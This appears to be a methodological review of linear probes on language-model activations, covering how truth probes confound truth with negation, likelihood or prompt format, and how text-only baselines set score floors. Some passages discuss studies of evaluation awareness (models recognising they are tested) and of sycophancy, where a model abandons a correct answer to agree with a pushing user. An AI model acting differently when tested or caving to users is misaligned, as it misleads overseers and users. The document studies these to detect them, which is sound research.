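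*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a version of this test that uses a bag-of-words classifier in place of the layer 0 probe. The task is to predict what capabilities a user's query requires, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. On 920 ordinary queries, the bag-of-words classifier scored 83.3% and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the classifier scored 38.6% and the probe 60.5%.

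The misleading queries show that the probe used more than the wording, since its lead over the word-based baseline doubled from 11 points on ordinary queries to 22 on misleading ones. The ordinary queries alone would have suggested that it did little more than recognise words, because the baseline was already strong there. But the probe's own accuracy also fell by 34 points on the misleading queries. Unless those queries are also harder for other reasons, a good part of the probe's accuracy on ordinary queries came from their wording.

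## Can a probe that starts at chance still read a surface feature?

A probe that starts at chance can still rely on a surface feature, because a low score at layer 0 excludes only the cues that the probe can read there. The blocks compute shallow properties of a text as well as deep ones. Depending on the model, the vector at the last token may reflect whether the sentence contains a negation, whether the prompt is laid out as a multiple-choice question, how long the text is, or how predictable its wording is. When every text ends with the same full stop, the embedding of that token contains none of this information. A probe that depends on one of these features therefore produces the same rising curve as a probe that depends on truth.

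*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives an example of such a probe. All the test sentences end in a full stop, which holds AUROC at layer 0 to 0.500. (Without the full stop, the average over six models was 0.534, because the last token was then the answer itself.) At layer 14 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements of facts not used in the fitting. On negated statements its AUROC was 0.079, meaning that it ranked most true statements below most false ones. The score on affirmative statements gave no sign of this failure.

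A transfer test at every layer can expose a surface feature. The experimenter trains a probe on one dataset, then scores it at the same layer on a second dataset in which the suspected cue reverses. If AUROC stays near 1, the probe does not depend on that cue. A value near 0 means the probe has found something that reverses along with the cue. A value near 0.5 is harder to interpret, since the probe's feature may be unrelated to the new labels, or two features may cancel out.

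### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and reproduced the good scores on unseen topics. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested probes from three layers on two negated datasets, in which about half the statements were true. Five of the six results were worse than chance.

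The probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts when their training data also included 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative originals of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that coincides with truth only in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed", each of which would have scored well on the original datasets.

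Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) extended the test to every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They used nine numbered tasks, and the higher-numbered tasks need more steps of retrieval or calculation.

| Task | What the statement involves | Example or form | Where a probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
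| F1 | One fact, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts | Two F0 statements joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | A count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
| F4 | A count over five cities | As F3, with a longer list | Late layers |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | As F4, for two countries at once | Late layers |
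| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers |

Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on the final token at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Each of their datasets contains 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and every statement ends in a full stop.

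Probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on other F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On F1, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but they classified F1 well in the middle layers. An accuracy curve for F0 alone would not show the failure on F1. A researcher who used that curve to choose any layer from 4 to 10 would have a probe that gets negated statements almost exactly backwards.

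Poulis and colleagues suggest that early-layer probes "may capture surface features rather than truth", and name sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone cannot be the feature, because every F0 statement is affirmative and every F1 statement is negated. A detector for "not" would give the same output for every statement within each dataset and score 0.5 on both.

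An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that separates true from false statements in both datasets but has the opposite relationship to truth in the second. One such feature is whether the city and country belong together, which holds for both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. Marks and Tegmark had proposed this feature as an alternative to truth and called it "close association". It is shallower than truth because it ignores what the sentence asserts, but it isn't a lexical shortcut, since computing it requires information about which city goes with which country.

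### The two directions, worked through

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but its sign flips between affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini gives simple formulas for both directions, using the average activations of four groups of statements: affirmative true (AT), affirmative false (AF), negated true (NT) and negated false (NF).

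$$t_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF}, \qquad t_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}$$

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_N$ are the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, $t_G$ is the general (polarity-invariant) direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent direction. The factors of one half only set the scale. Therefore, $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and $t_N = t_G - t_P$.

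Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that a probe has learned $t_A$ from affirmative statements and that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular. Leaving out noise, a common factor and a constant that is the same for all statements of one polarity, the probe's score is

$$\text{score} = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P \rVert^2\big)$$

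For affirmative statements the two terms add, so the probe is right whatever their relative sizes. For negated statements they oppose each other, so the probe is right only if $t_G$ is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of it and $t_G$ about 0.10. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. As a simplification, the table uses these shares in place of the squared lengths and applies the formula to two true statements.

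| Statement | From $t_G$, layer 7 | From $t_P$, layer 7 | Score, layer 7 | Score, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | +0.10 | +0.38 | +0.48 | +0.66 |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | +0.10 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 0 |

At layer 7, the probe gives the affirmative statement a high score and the negated one a negative score, although both are true. The false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" would get +0.28 and rank above the true negated one. If the noise is small, this happens with almost every pair, so AUROC falls to about 0. At layer 12 the two terms cancel, so the probe should be close to chance on negated statements. In deeper layers $t_G$ dominates and $t_P$ shrinks, and the scores are in the right order.

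The formulas also show how far apart the two truth directions are, because

$$t_A \cdot t_N = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

When $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, $t_A$ and $t_N$ point in broadly opposite directions. They are perpendicular when $t_P$ and $t_G$ are the same length, and they line up when $t_G$ is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw the same three phases in their plots of Llama 2 13B.

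Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between $t_A$ and $t_N$ at layer 14 of the Qwen model. If the two vectors are equally long, $t_P$ has about 2.4 times the squared length of $t_G$, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements. But $t_G$ alone had an AUROC of 0.954 on the same statements, so the model had already produced a usable general signal at that layer. The probe missed it because the affirmative training data did not distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$.

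This result is relevant to the claim by Poulis and colleagues that the model has not yet computed the truth direction in early layers. In their data, $t_G$ already accounts for about a tenth of the truth-related variance at layer 7. Training a probe on both F0 and F1 at that layer would show whether that tenth is enough to classify statements, which a failed transfer from F0 alone cannot show.

### Is the two-dimensional account a stage in processing?

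Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in Llama and Gemma models and presented it as universal. Their classifier, which uses both directions, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. However, they analysed only one layer of each model (layer 12 for the Llama 3 model).

Poulis and colleagues point out that the general and polarity-dependent directions happen to have about equal shares at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The polarity-dependent direction dominates a few layers earlier, and the general one dominates later. Poulis and colleagues therefore reinterpret the two-dimensional subspace as a stage of transition in the model's processing. The two papers agree on the directions but disagree about whether their balance at one layer describes the whole model. The measurements across layers favour Poulis and colleagues on that point.

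The transition comes at different depths in different models. In Llama 3.1 8B the inversion lasts until about a third of the way up, while in Vicidomini's Qwen model it is still nearly complete halfway up. Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance results come from the last eight or so layers of LLaMA 30b. Their probes were small neural networks that read the last word instead of a full stop, and they used different statements, so the late failure may not have the same cause. Still, choosing a layer beyond the middle does not guarantee that a truth probe can handle negation.

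Probes also depend on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes. In the early and middle layers, the directions of these probes had little in common with those of the probes for plain statements, and for F0 to F2 the two sets became almost perpendicular. Probes trained on plain F0 and F1 statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when tested on statements with the question added.

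Two controls narrow down the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth becomes readable. A prefix of unrelated words with the same number of tokens produced much the same layer-by-layer pattern as plain statements, so the extra length does not explain the change.

### How expected the text is

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so training favors computing how well a word fits the text before it. True statements are often more predictable than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to it.

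| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| City and country | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish word and English meaning | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe for expected text would therefore do well on plain city statements and badly on negated ones, much like a probe for close association. The inversion that Poulis and colleagues found fits either feature.

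Marks and Tegmark built a dataset to separate whether a text is true from how likely it is. It contains 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to the original LLaMA 13B. A probe trained on these texts learns about likelihood but not truth, so its accuracy on factual statements shows how well likelihood alone can distinguish true statements from false ones.

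### Prompt format at every reported layer

Format is a surface feature spread over many tokens. A multiple-choice question, for example, has a stem, four lettered options and line breaks in particular places, and no single token's embedding is enough to identify that layout. Attention can combine information about these parts at the last token.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether prompt format explains evaluation awareness, the apparent ability of language models to recognise when they are being tested. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests and treated high accuracy as evidence of this ability. Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary requests, so Devbunova varied purpose and format separately.

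| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests from ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Opening user requests from ShareGPT |

The usual training data contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Devbunova matched the lengths of these two sets because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median request only 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. The probes read the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper gives results for layers 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31.

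At all five layers, these probes classified 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten user requests as evaluation and none of the casual MuTual prompts, so their classifications matched the format in both cells where format and purpose disagree. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone, but without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cue. Small details of layout did matter, since some of the first rewrites included an answer by mistake, and removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

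Devbunova then trained probes on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. On held-out prompts, the new probes classified only 4.8% to 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluation and recognised 98.6% to 100% of the MuTual prompts. The same layers therefore contained a signal that the usual probes had missed, and the training data determined which signal a probe used.

It is less certain that the second signal is evaluation context. Devbunova writes that the probe learned the underlying concept, but each cell comes from a different source, and the test prompts come from the same four sources as the training prompts. The MuTual turns are shorter than the other texts and come from scripted dialogues, while the rewritten requests all passed through DeepSeek-V3. A probe could therefore reach these scores by recognising the sources. Testing it on a benchmark and a collection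 of user requests, both absent from training, would help show whether it had learned the concept or the sources.

The paper covers no layer below layer 8, so it does not show where the curve starts. But the results at layers 8 to 31 are nearly identical, so in this case probing a deeper layer did not keep the probe from reading the format cue.

### Does depth lead steadily from words to meaning?

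*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* gives two kinds of evidence against an assumption behind many readings of layer-wise accuracy curves, that representations shift gradually from words in early layers to meaning in later ones. If that were true, a peak in the middle of the network would itself suggest that a probe no longer relies on the wording.

One test groups an original sentence with a paraphrase and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but changes the meaning.

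- original: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The paper reports results for 125,000 such comparisons on factual prompts and for 4,752 groups of image captions like the ones above. It covers Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning.

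Shared words caused errors throughout the network, although fewer in the later layers. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered with mean-pooled activations, while with last-token activations it mostly stayed flat or improved slowly over the same range. Even the specialised models, which were almost perfect on the factual prompts, had difficulty when only an attribute or a relation changed, as with "inside" and "outside".

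The other evidence comes from the paper's probes for token identity. Their accuracy is lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovers in later layers and declines again near the output. On most types of task in a standard set of text-embedding benchmarks, performance also stalled or fell in roughly the same region, between 40% and 60% of the model's depth. If the middle layers were replacing information about words with information about meaning, tasks that depend on meaning should have improved there.

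Neither measurement shows that a given truth probe relies on words. The sentence test compares whole vectors, whereas a linear probe uses one direction, which can separate the classes well even if wording determines most of the distances between vectors. The token probes read each token at its own position, so they don't measure how much information about earlier words remains at the final full stop. These limits also explain how the middle layers can look poor on these measurements while Poulis and colleagues find that truth probes begin to handle negation there. The paper undermines the inference from depth to meaning, because the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is not evidence about what the probe reads.

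### Probes that do transfer

Some probes pass demanding transfer tests from the middle layers onwards. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step arithmetic and tested it on statements about cities, which share almost no vocabulary with the equations. The probe's average AUROC over F0, F1 and F2 was 0.96 at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

The average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.96, and no AUROC can exceed 1, so the score on negated statements was at least 0.88. A probe for close association would score near 0 on these statements. A probe for expected text should also score below 0.5 if negated truths are as improbable for this model as for Llama 2 70B. This is good evidence that the late-layer probe reads something closer to correctness than to either of those features.

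The same probes stop transferring when the task needs more intermediate results. The probe trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on two-step problems. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city counts. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of length.

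In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that successes and failures like these are compatible because models contain some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only one. Their main tests used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They chose layer 33, a little under halfway up, because probes transferred best there. Transfer also peaked at intermediate layers in the other models they tested.

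Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Part of this transfer may come from a shared cue. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write false versions of true claims, and in every category except ethics it sometimes did this by inserting a negation, as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". If a third of the false claims contained a negation and no true claim did, a negation detector would transfer perfectly between those categories, with an AUROC of 0.67 in each. The remaining false claims substitute a wrong name or quantity, so this cue alone cannot account for a score of 0.99.

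The probes failed on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. Probes trained on the second dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, a partial reversal like the one caused by negation.

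A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists even where transfer between individual datasets fails. They also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes scored high in their own domain and close to chance in the others, so narrow directions exist as well.

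The evidence for the narrow directions is easier to interpret, because each works on one dataset and fails on others. A general direction, which works on all of them, could be a sum of narrow ones. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why adding narrow directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B mostly improved its preference for correct answers, while adding the general direction slightly worsened it.

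Testing a jointly trained probe on a domain absent from its training data would help distinguish a general direction from such a sum. The closest result in the paper comes from probes trained on the factual and ethical datasets and tested on agreement with the user. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their AUROC was 0.74 before the model was trained to be a chat assistant and 0.62 afterward.

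## What does a text-only baseline catch that the embedding layer misses?

A classifier trained on the raw text can use cues that depend on word order, which a probe on averaged embeddings cannot use because averaging discards that order. Most text-only baselines count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters, and pass the counts to a simple classifier such as logistic regression.

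Comparisons of size show the difference. The mean-pooled vector at layer 0 for "a is larger than b" is

$$\bar{h} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(e_a + e_{\text{is}} + e_{\text{larger}} + e_{\text{than}} + e_b\right)$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ in "a is larger than b" gives "b is larger than a" and only changes the order in which the token embeddings are summed. If the model adds no position vectors, the probe receives the same input for both statements and gives both the same answer. Exactly one of those answers is right, because one statement is true and the other is false. On any set of complete pairs, accuracy is therefore 50% and AUROC is 0.5, however powerful the probe. A classifier that uses only single-word counts fails in the same way.

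A classifier that counts two-word phrases can get every statement right. If "a is" has weight $+a$ and "than b" has weight $-b$, the total is $a - b$, which is positive exactly when the statement is true. "Seventy is larger than sixty" scores 70 − 60 = 10, and the swapped version scores −10.

The classifier can learn suitable weights from the labels, because statements that end in a small number are mostly true and those that end in a large number are mostly false. A pooled probe at layer 0 can therefore score at chance on a dataset in which short phrases are enough to predict every label.

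The two averages are equal only if the tokens are the same. In Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, the first number starts with a capital letter, and many tokenizers give "Sixty" and "sixty" different tokens. A pooled probe could use that difference to tell which number came first. Lowercasing the text may not prevent this, because many tokenizers also merge a word with the space before it. Starting every text with the same word, such as "Claim:", and writing the rest in lower case would fix both problems.

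### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds the text-only baseline into a general scale for probe scores. The floor is the best score that a declared set of simple inputs allows. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between floor and ceiling. For a numerical target $T$, simple inputs $O$ and full input $I$, Garg defines them as

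$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$$

$\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in the target once $O$ is known, so the floor $\rho_O^2$ is the share of the variance that the simple inputs can explain. A probe that reaches $R_H^2$ on the model's activations gets the normalised score

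$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

At $U = 0$ the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and at $U = 1$ it recovers everything the full input allows. For categories such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the coordinates of places around the world had an R² of 0.91 on Llama 2 70B. Garg predicted the same coordinates from the spelling of the names, using counts of every run of two to four characters, and reached 0.61. With the ceiling set to 1,

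$$U = \frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = \frac{0.30}{0.39} \approx 0.77$$

The probe explains about three quarters of the variance that spelling does not. A probe with an R² of 0.6 on this dataset would have shown nothing beyond what can be predicted from the names alone.

The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can disappear in two ways. The floor rises when the target barely depends on anything beyond the simple inputs, and the ceiling falls when the full input contains little information about the target. In both cases, the raw score can change even if the model's representation is just as good.

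Garg demonstrated this with small transformers trained on simulated meta-analyses. Each input lists the estimated effects and sampling variances of 32 studies. The true effect also varies between studies, and the model has to infer how much. The probe predicts the total precision of the studies, which depends on both sources of variation, while the baseline uses only the sampling variances.

When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$, the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered, went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the representation got worse. Because Garg generated these data, the floor and ceiling could be computed exactly, which isn't possible with real text.

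### Four published claims against a text floor

Garg then computed floors for four well-known sets of probes. A text floor requires only the texts, the labels and the train-test split, without access to the model. For each floor, Garg trained linear models, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network on the simple inputs, picked the one that did best on validation data and scored it once on the test set.

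| Property | Score | Floor | Probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world places | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, US places | R² | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location, New York City places | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello square: black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth: number comparisons to translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
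| Truth: cities to negated translations | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| User's age | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The geography and truth rows use Llama 2 70B, and the Othello rows use linear probes. In the second truth row, "cities" means training on both plain and negated statements.

Gurnee and Tegmark reordered place names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" to keep the state out of the final token, but an n-gram baseline can still use "Iowa" because it remains in the name. Even so, this baseline performs well below the probes on world and US places, so the claim that the activations contain more information than the names still holds.

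The claim does not hold for New York City. The floor there has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which contains the 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.36. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below the interval. Many of the place names include a borough or a number, which could be enough to place them roughly. Because the largest model did best, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities. Garg points out that a larger model might simply make better use of the borough names.

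Spelling also carries some information about dates. For the death years of historical figures, the text-only baseline scored 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the probe on the larger model. For the release dates of films, songs and books, the baseline scored only 0.16, compared with 0.89 for the probe. That dataset keeps all of a creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, which may be why spelling patterns learned in training helped so little on the test set.

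In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves and reported that probes could recover the state of the board. Garg's baseline for this claim uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without computing the flips. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the model reaches only 74%, so the placement information is more than enough to explain its score. A nonlinear probe reaches 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

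In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares by whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, the floor is 81% and a linear probe scores 99%. The model evidently tracks the flips, but the black-or-white probe missed them. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. A score below the floor can therefore come from labels that do not suit the probe.

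Word and character n-grams predicted truth with 45% to 65% accuracy on nine of Marks and Tegmark's eleven datasets, where chance is about 50%. On the other two, which are number comparisons, they reached 99% ("larger than") and 97% ("smaller than"). The accuracy of a truth probe trained and tested on either of those two is therefore almost no evidence of anything beyond the wording, as expected from the swapped pairs.

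Transfer between datasets gives much better evidence. N-grams learned from the number comparisons scored at chance (49%) on Spanish–English translations, where the published probes scored 97%. N-grams learned from plain and negated statements about cities scored at chance (50%) on negated translations, where the probes scored 96% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% on the larger one.

The transfer to negated translations is more convincing than the transfer to plain translations. The numbers and translations datasets share so few words that an n-gram classifier could hardly transfer between them, so beating it is a modest achievement. A probe that had learned how probable a text is might also do well on plain translations, because Llama 2 70B assigns higher probability to the correct ones. But it should fail on negated translations, where the correlation between truth and probability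 reverses.

A third transfer test shows how a floor below chance can help diagnose a probe. An n-gram classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a large number after "than" indicates that a "larger than" statement is false but a "smaller than" statement is true. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, almost exactly as if it were classifying statements by the size of the second number. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right. When the floor is this far below chance, Garg compares the scores directly instead of computing $U$.

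Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A text-only baseline that uses n-grams of the conversations reaches 92% to 98%, and the accuracies of all four probes fall within its 95% interval. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scores slightly below the baseline on every attribute.

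Language models playing users had written the conversations, with instructions to reflect the attribute. N-grams from the user turns alone did as well as n-grams from the whole conversation, so the cues are in the user turns. Some of these cues reflect the generating model's writing style. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat conversations, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes available.

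### What the normalised score leaves open

Garg could not estimate a ceiling for places, truth or user attributes, because no one can compute how well the full text determines the answer. If the real ceiling is below 1, setting it to 1 makes a positive $U$ too low. For example, some towns share a name, so no method could place all of them correctly. If the ceiling for world places were 0.95, $U$ would be 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88.

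An underestimated floor instead makes $U$ too high. Garg's floors are the best scores that a few standard methods achieved on the probe's own training data, and a stronger method could raise them. With a floor of 0.70 for world places, $U$ would fall from 0.77 to 0.70. Because the two errors bias $U$ in opposite directions, Garg treats it as approximate. $U$ is least reliable when headroom is small, and only the raw scores are worth comparing then. For education, for example, a steering probe four points below a floor of 97% gets a $U$ of −1.17.

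The verdict also depends on which inputs count as simple. If the floor for Othello uses only the move number and the square's position, the linear black-or-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of falling below the floor. Garg therefore recommends declaring the inputs before looking at the probe's score. If no choice is obvious, the alternative is to report a series of floors, each using more inputs than the last.

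For language, the definition of headroom has a further problem. The n-grams of a short name contain nearly everything in the name, so a perfect predictor would do almost equally well from either, and headroom as defined above would be close to zero. In practice, the floor is below the ceiling because the n-gram classifier learns only from the probe's training labels. Headroom above a text floor therefore measures everything the model adds, whether it computed the property from the words or stored facts about the words during pretraining.

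A high text-only baseline does not show that the model lacks the property. If conversations state the user's age, probing them cannot show whether the model represents age or only that statement, and Garg says that the user-attribute results leave the question open. A low baseline also does not guarantee that a successful probe detects the property. N-grams are at chance on plain statements about cities, and the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on such statements beat that baseline but failed on negated statements, so they were detecting something other than truth.

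### Surface cues in truth benchmarks

A much cruder text baseline is enough to reveal problems in some datasets. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 benchmarks with a logistic regression that had no access to the question and used only six features unrelated to the subject matter: the number of negations, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and the share of distinct words.

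| Benchmark | AUROC from six features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with invented ones. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so length nearly determines the label. HaluBench has the same flaw because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The problem is less obvious in MedHallu, a medical benchmark, where length alone gives an AUROC of 0.710 and adding the other features raises it to 0.821.

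In TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the main cue is negation. Removing the two negation features lowers AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly natural, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. But a probe trained on the dataset could learn to recognise denials instead of truth.

Length is another cue that an embedding-layer baseline can easily miss. Repeating a text doubles its length but leaves its average embedding unchanged. A probe trained on that average can detect length only indirectly, for example because a single full stop makes up a larger share of a short text.

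Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether classifiers on frozen model representations, which are effectively probes, learn these cues. They had a language model write 131 new answer pairs in which the false answer has features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation, hedging and greater length. Nine classifiers trained on the full TruthfulQA had to pick the true answer in each pair. Five did worse than chance, and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time.

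They then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the six features, which left 476 of the original 790. The Llama classifier trained on this subset scored 45.0% on the same reversed test. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the improvement came from removing the cues. On a second set of 131 pairs, written without attention to the features, the classifier scored 63.4% when trained on the full dataset and 61.1% when trained on the cleaned subset. That difference is well within chance, so only the reversed test showed that the cleaned subset produced a better classifier.

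Namjoo and colleagues point out that a low score on this audit does not prove that a dataset is clean. In the number comparisons, for example, swapping the two numbers leaves all six features unchanged. The audit would therefore score a complete set of pairs at exactly 0.5, although an n-gram classifier can label them almost perfectly.

### Probe studies that report a text baseline

Several recent studies report a text-only score beside their probes' scores, and the gap between the two varies widely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both the majority class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. The text classifiers use one- and two-word phrases along with features such as the length of the question and the number of capitalised words. The paper reports the probe's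 peak accuracy minus the accuracy of the strongest baseline. This difference favours the probe if the peak layer is chosen using the test data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses probes to sort questions by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which grades educational tasks from recalling facts to creating something new. The probes reach 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, a text-only baseline, and 16.7% for chance. The probes therefore gain 17 of the 27 points between TF-IDF and perfect accuracy, or 63%.

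The same study also tried sentence embeddings, vectors from a separate model that summarise a whole text. They scored only 62%, so a more sophisticated representation of the text can be a weaker baseline than counting words. The verb in a question is probably a strong cue to its level, as "list" is for recall and "design" is for creation. A sentence embedding may mainly reflect the question's topic, which would make that cue harder to detect.

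Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a much smaller gap. They studied conversations in which a user pushes back and the model either gives in or holds its position. They trained separate probes for disputes about facts and about opinions, and compared them with TF-IDF on the response text.

| Model | Dispute | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe AUROC |
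|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The near-tie for Gemma is unsurprising, because when a model gives in, its response usually includes an explicit concession. One of Gemma's published responses begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" Baez and colleagues conclude that the Gemma probe may rely partly on such wording, and that the Llama probe captures at least a little more than the text.

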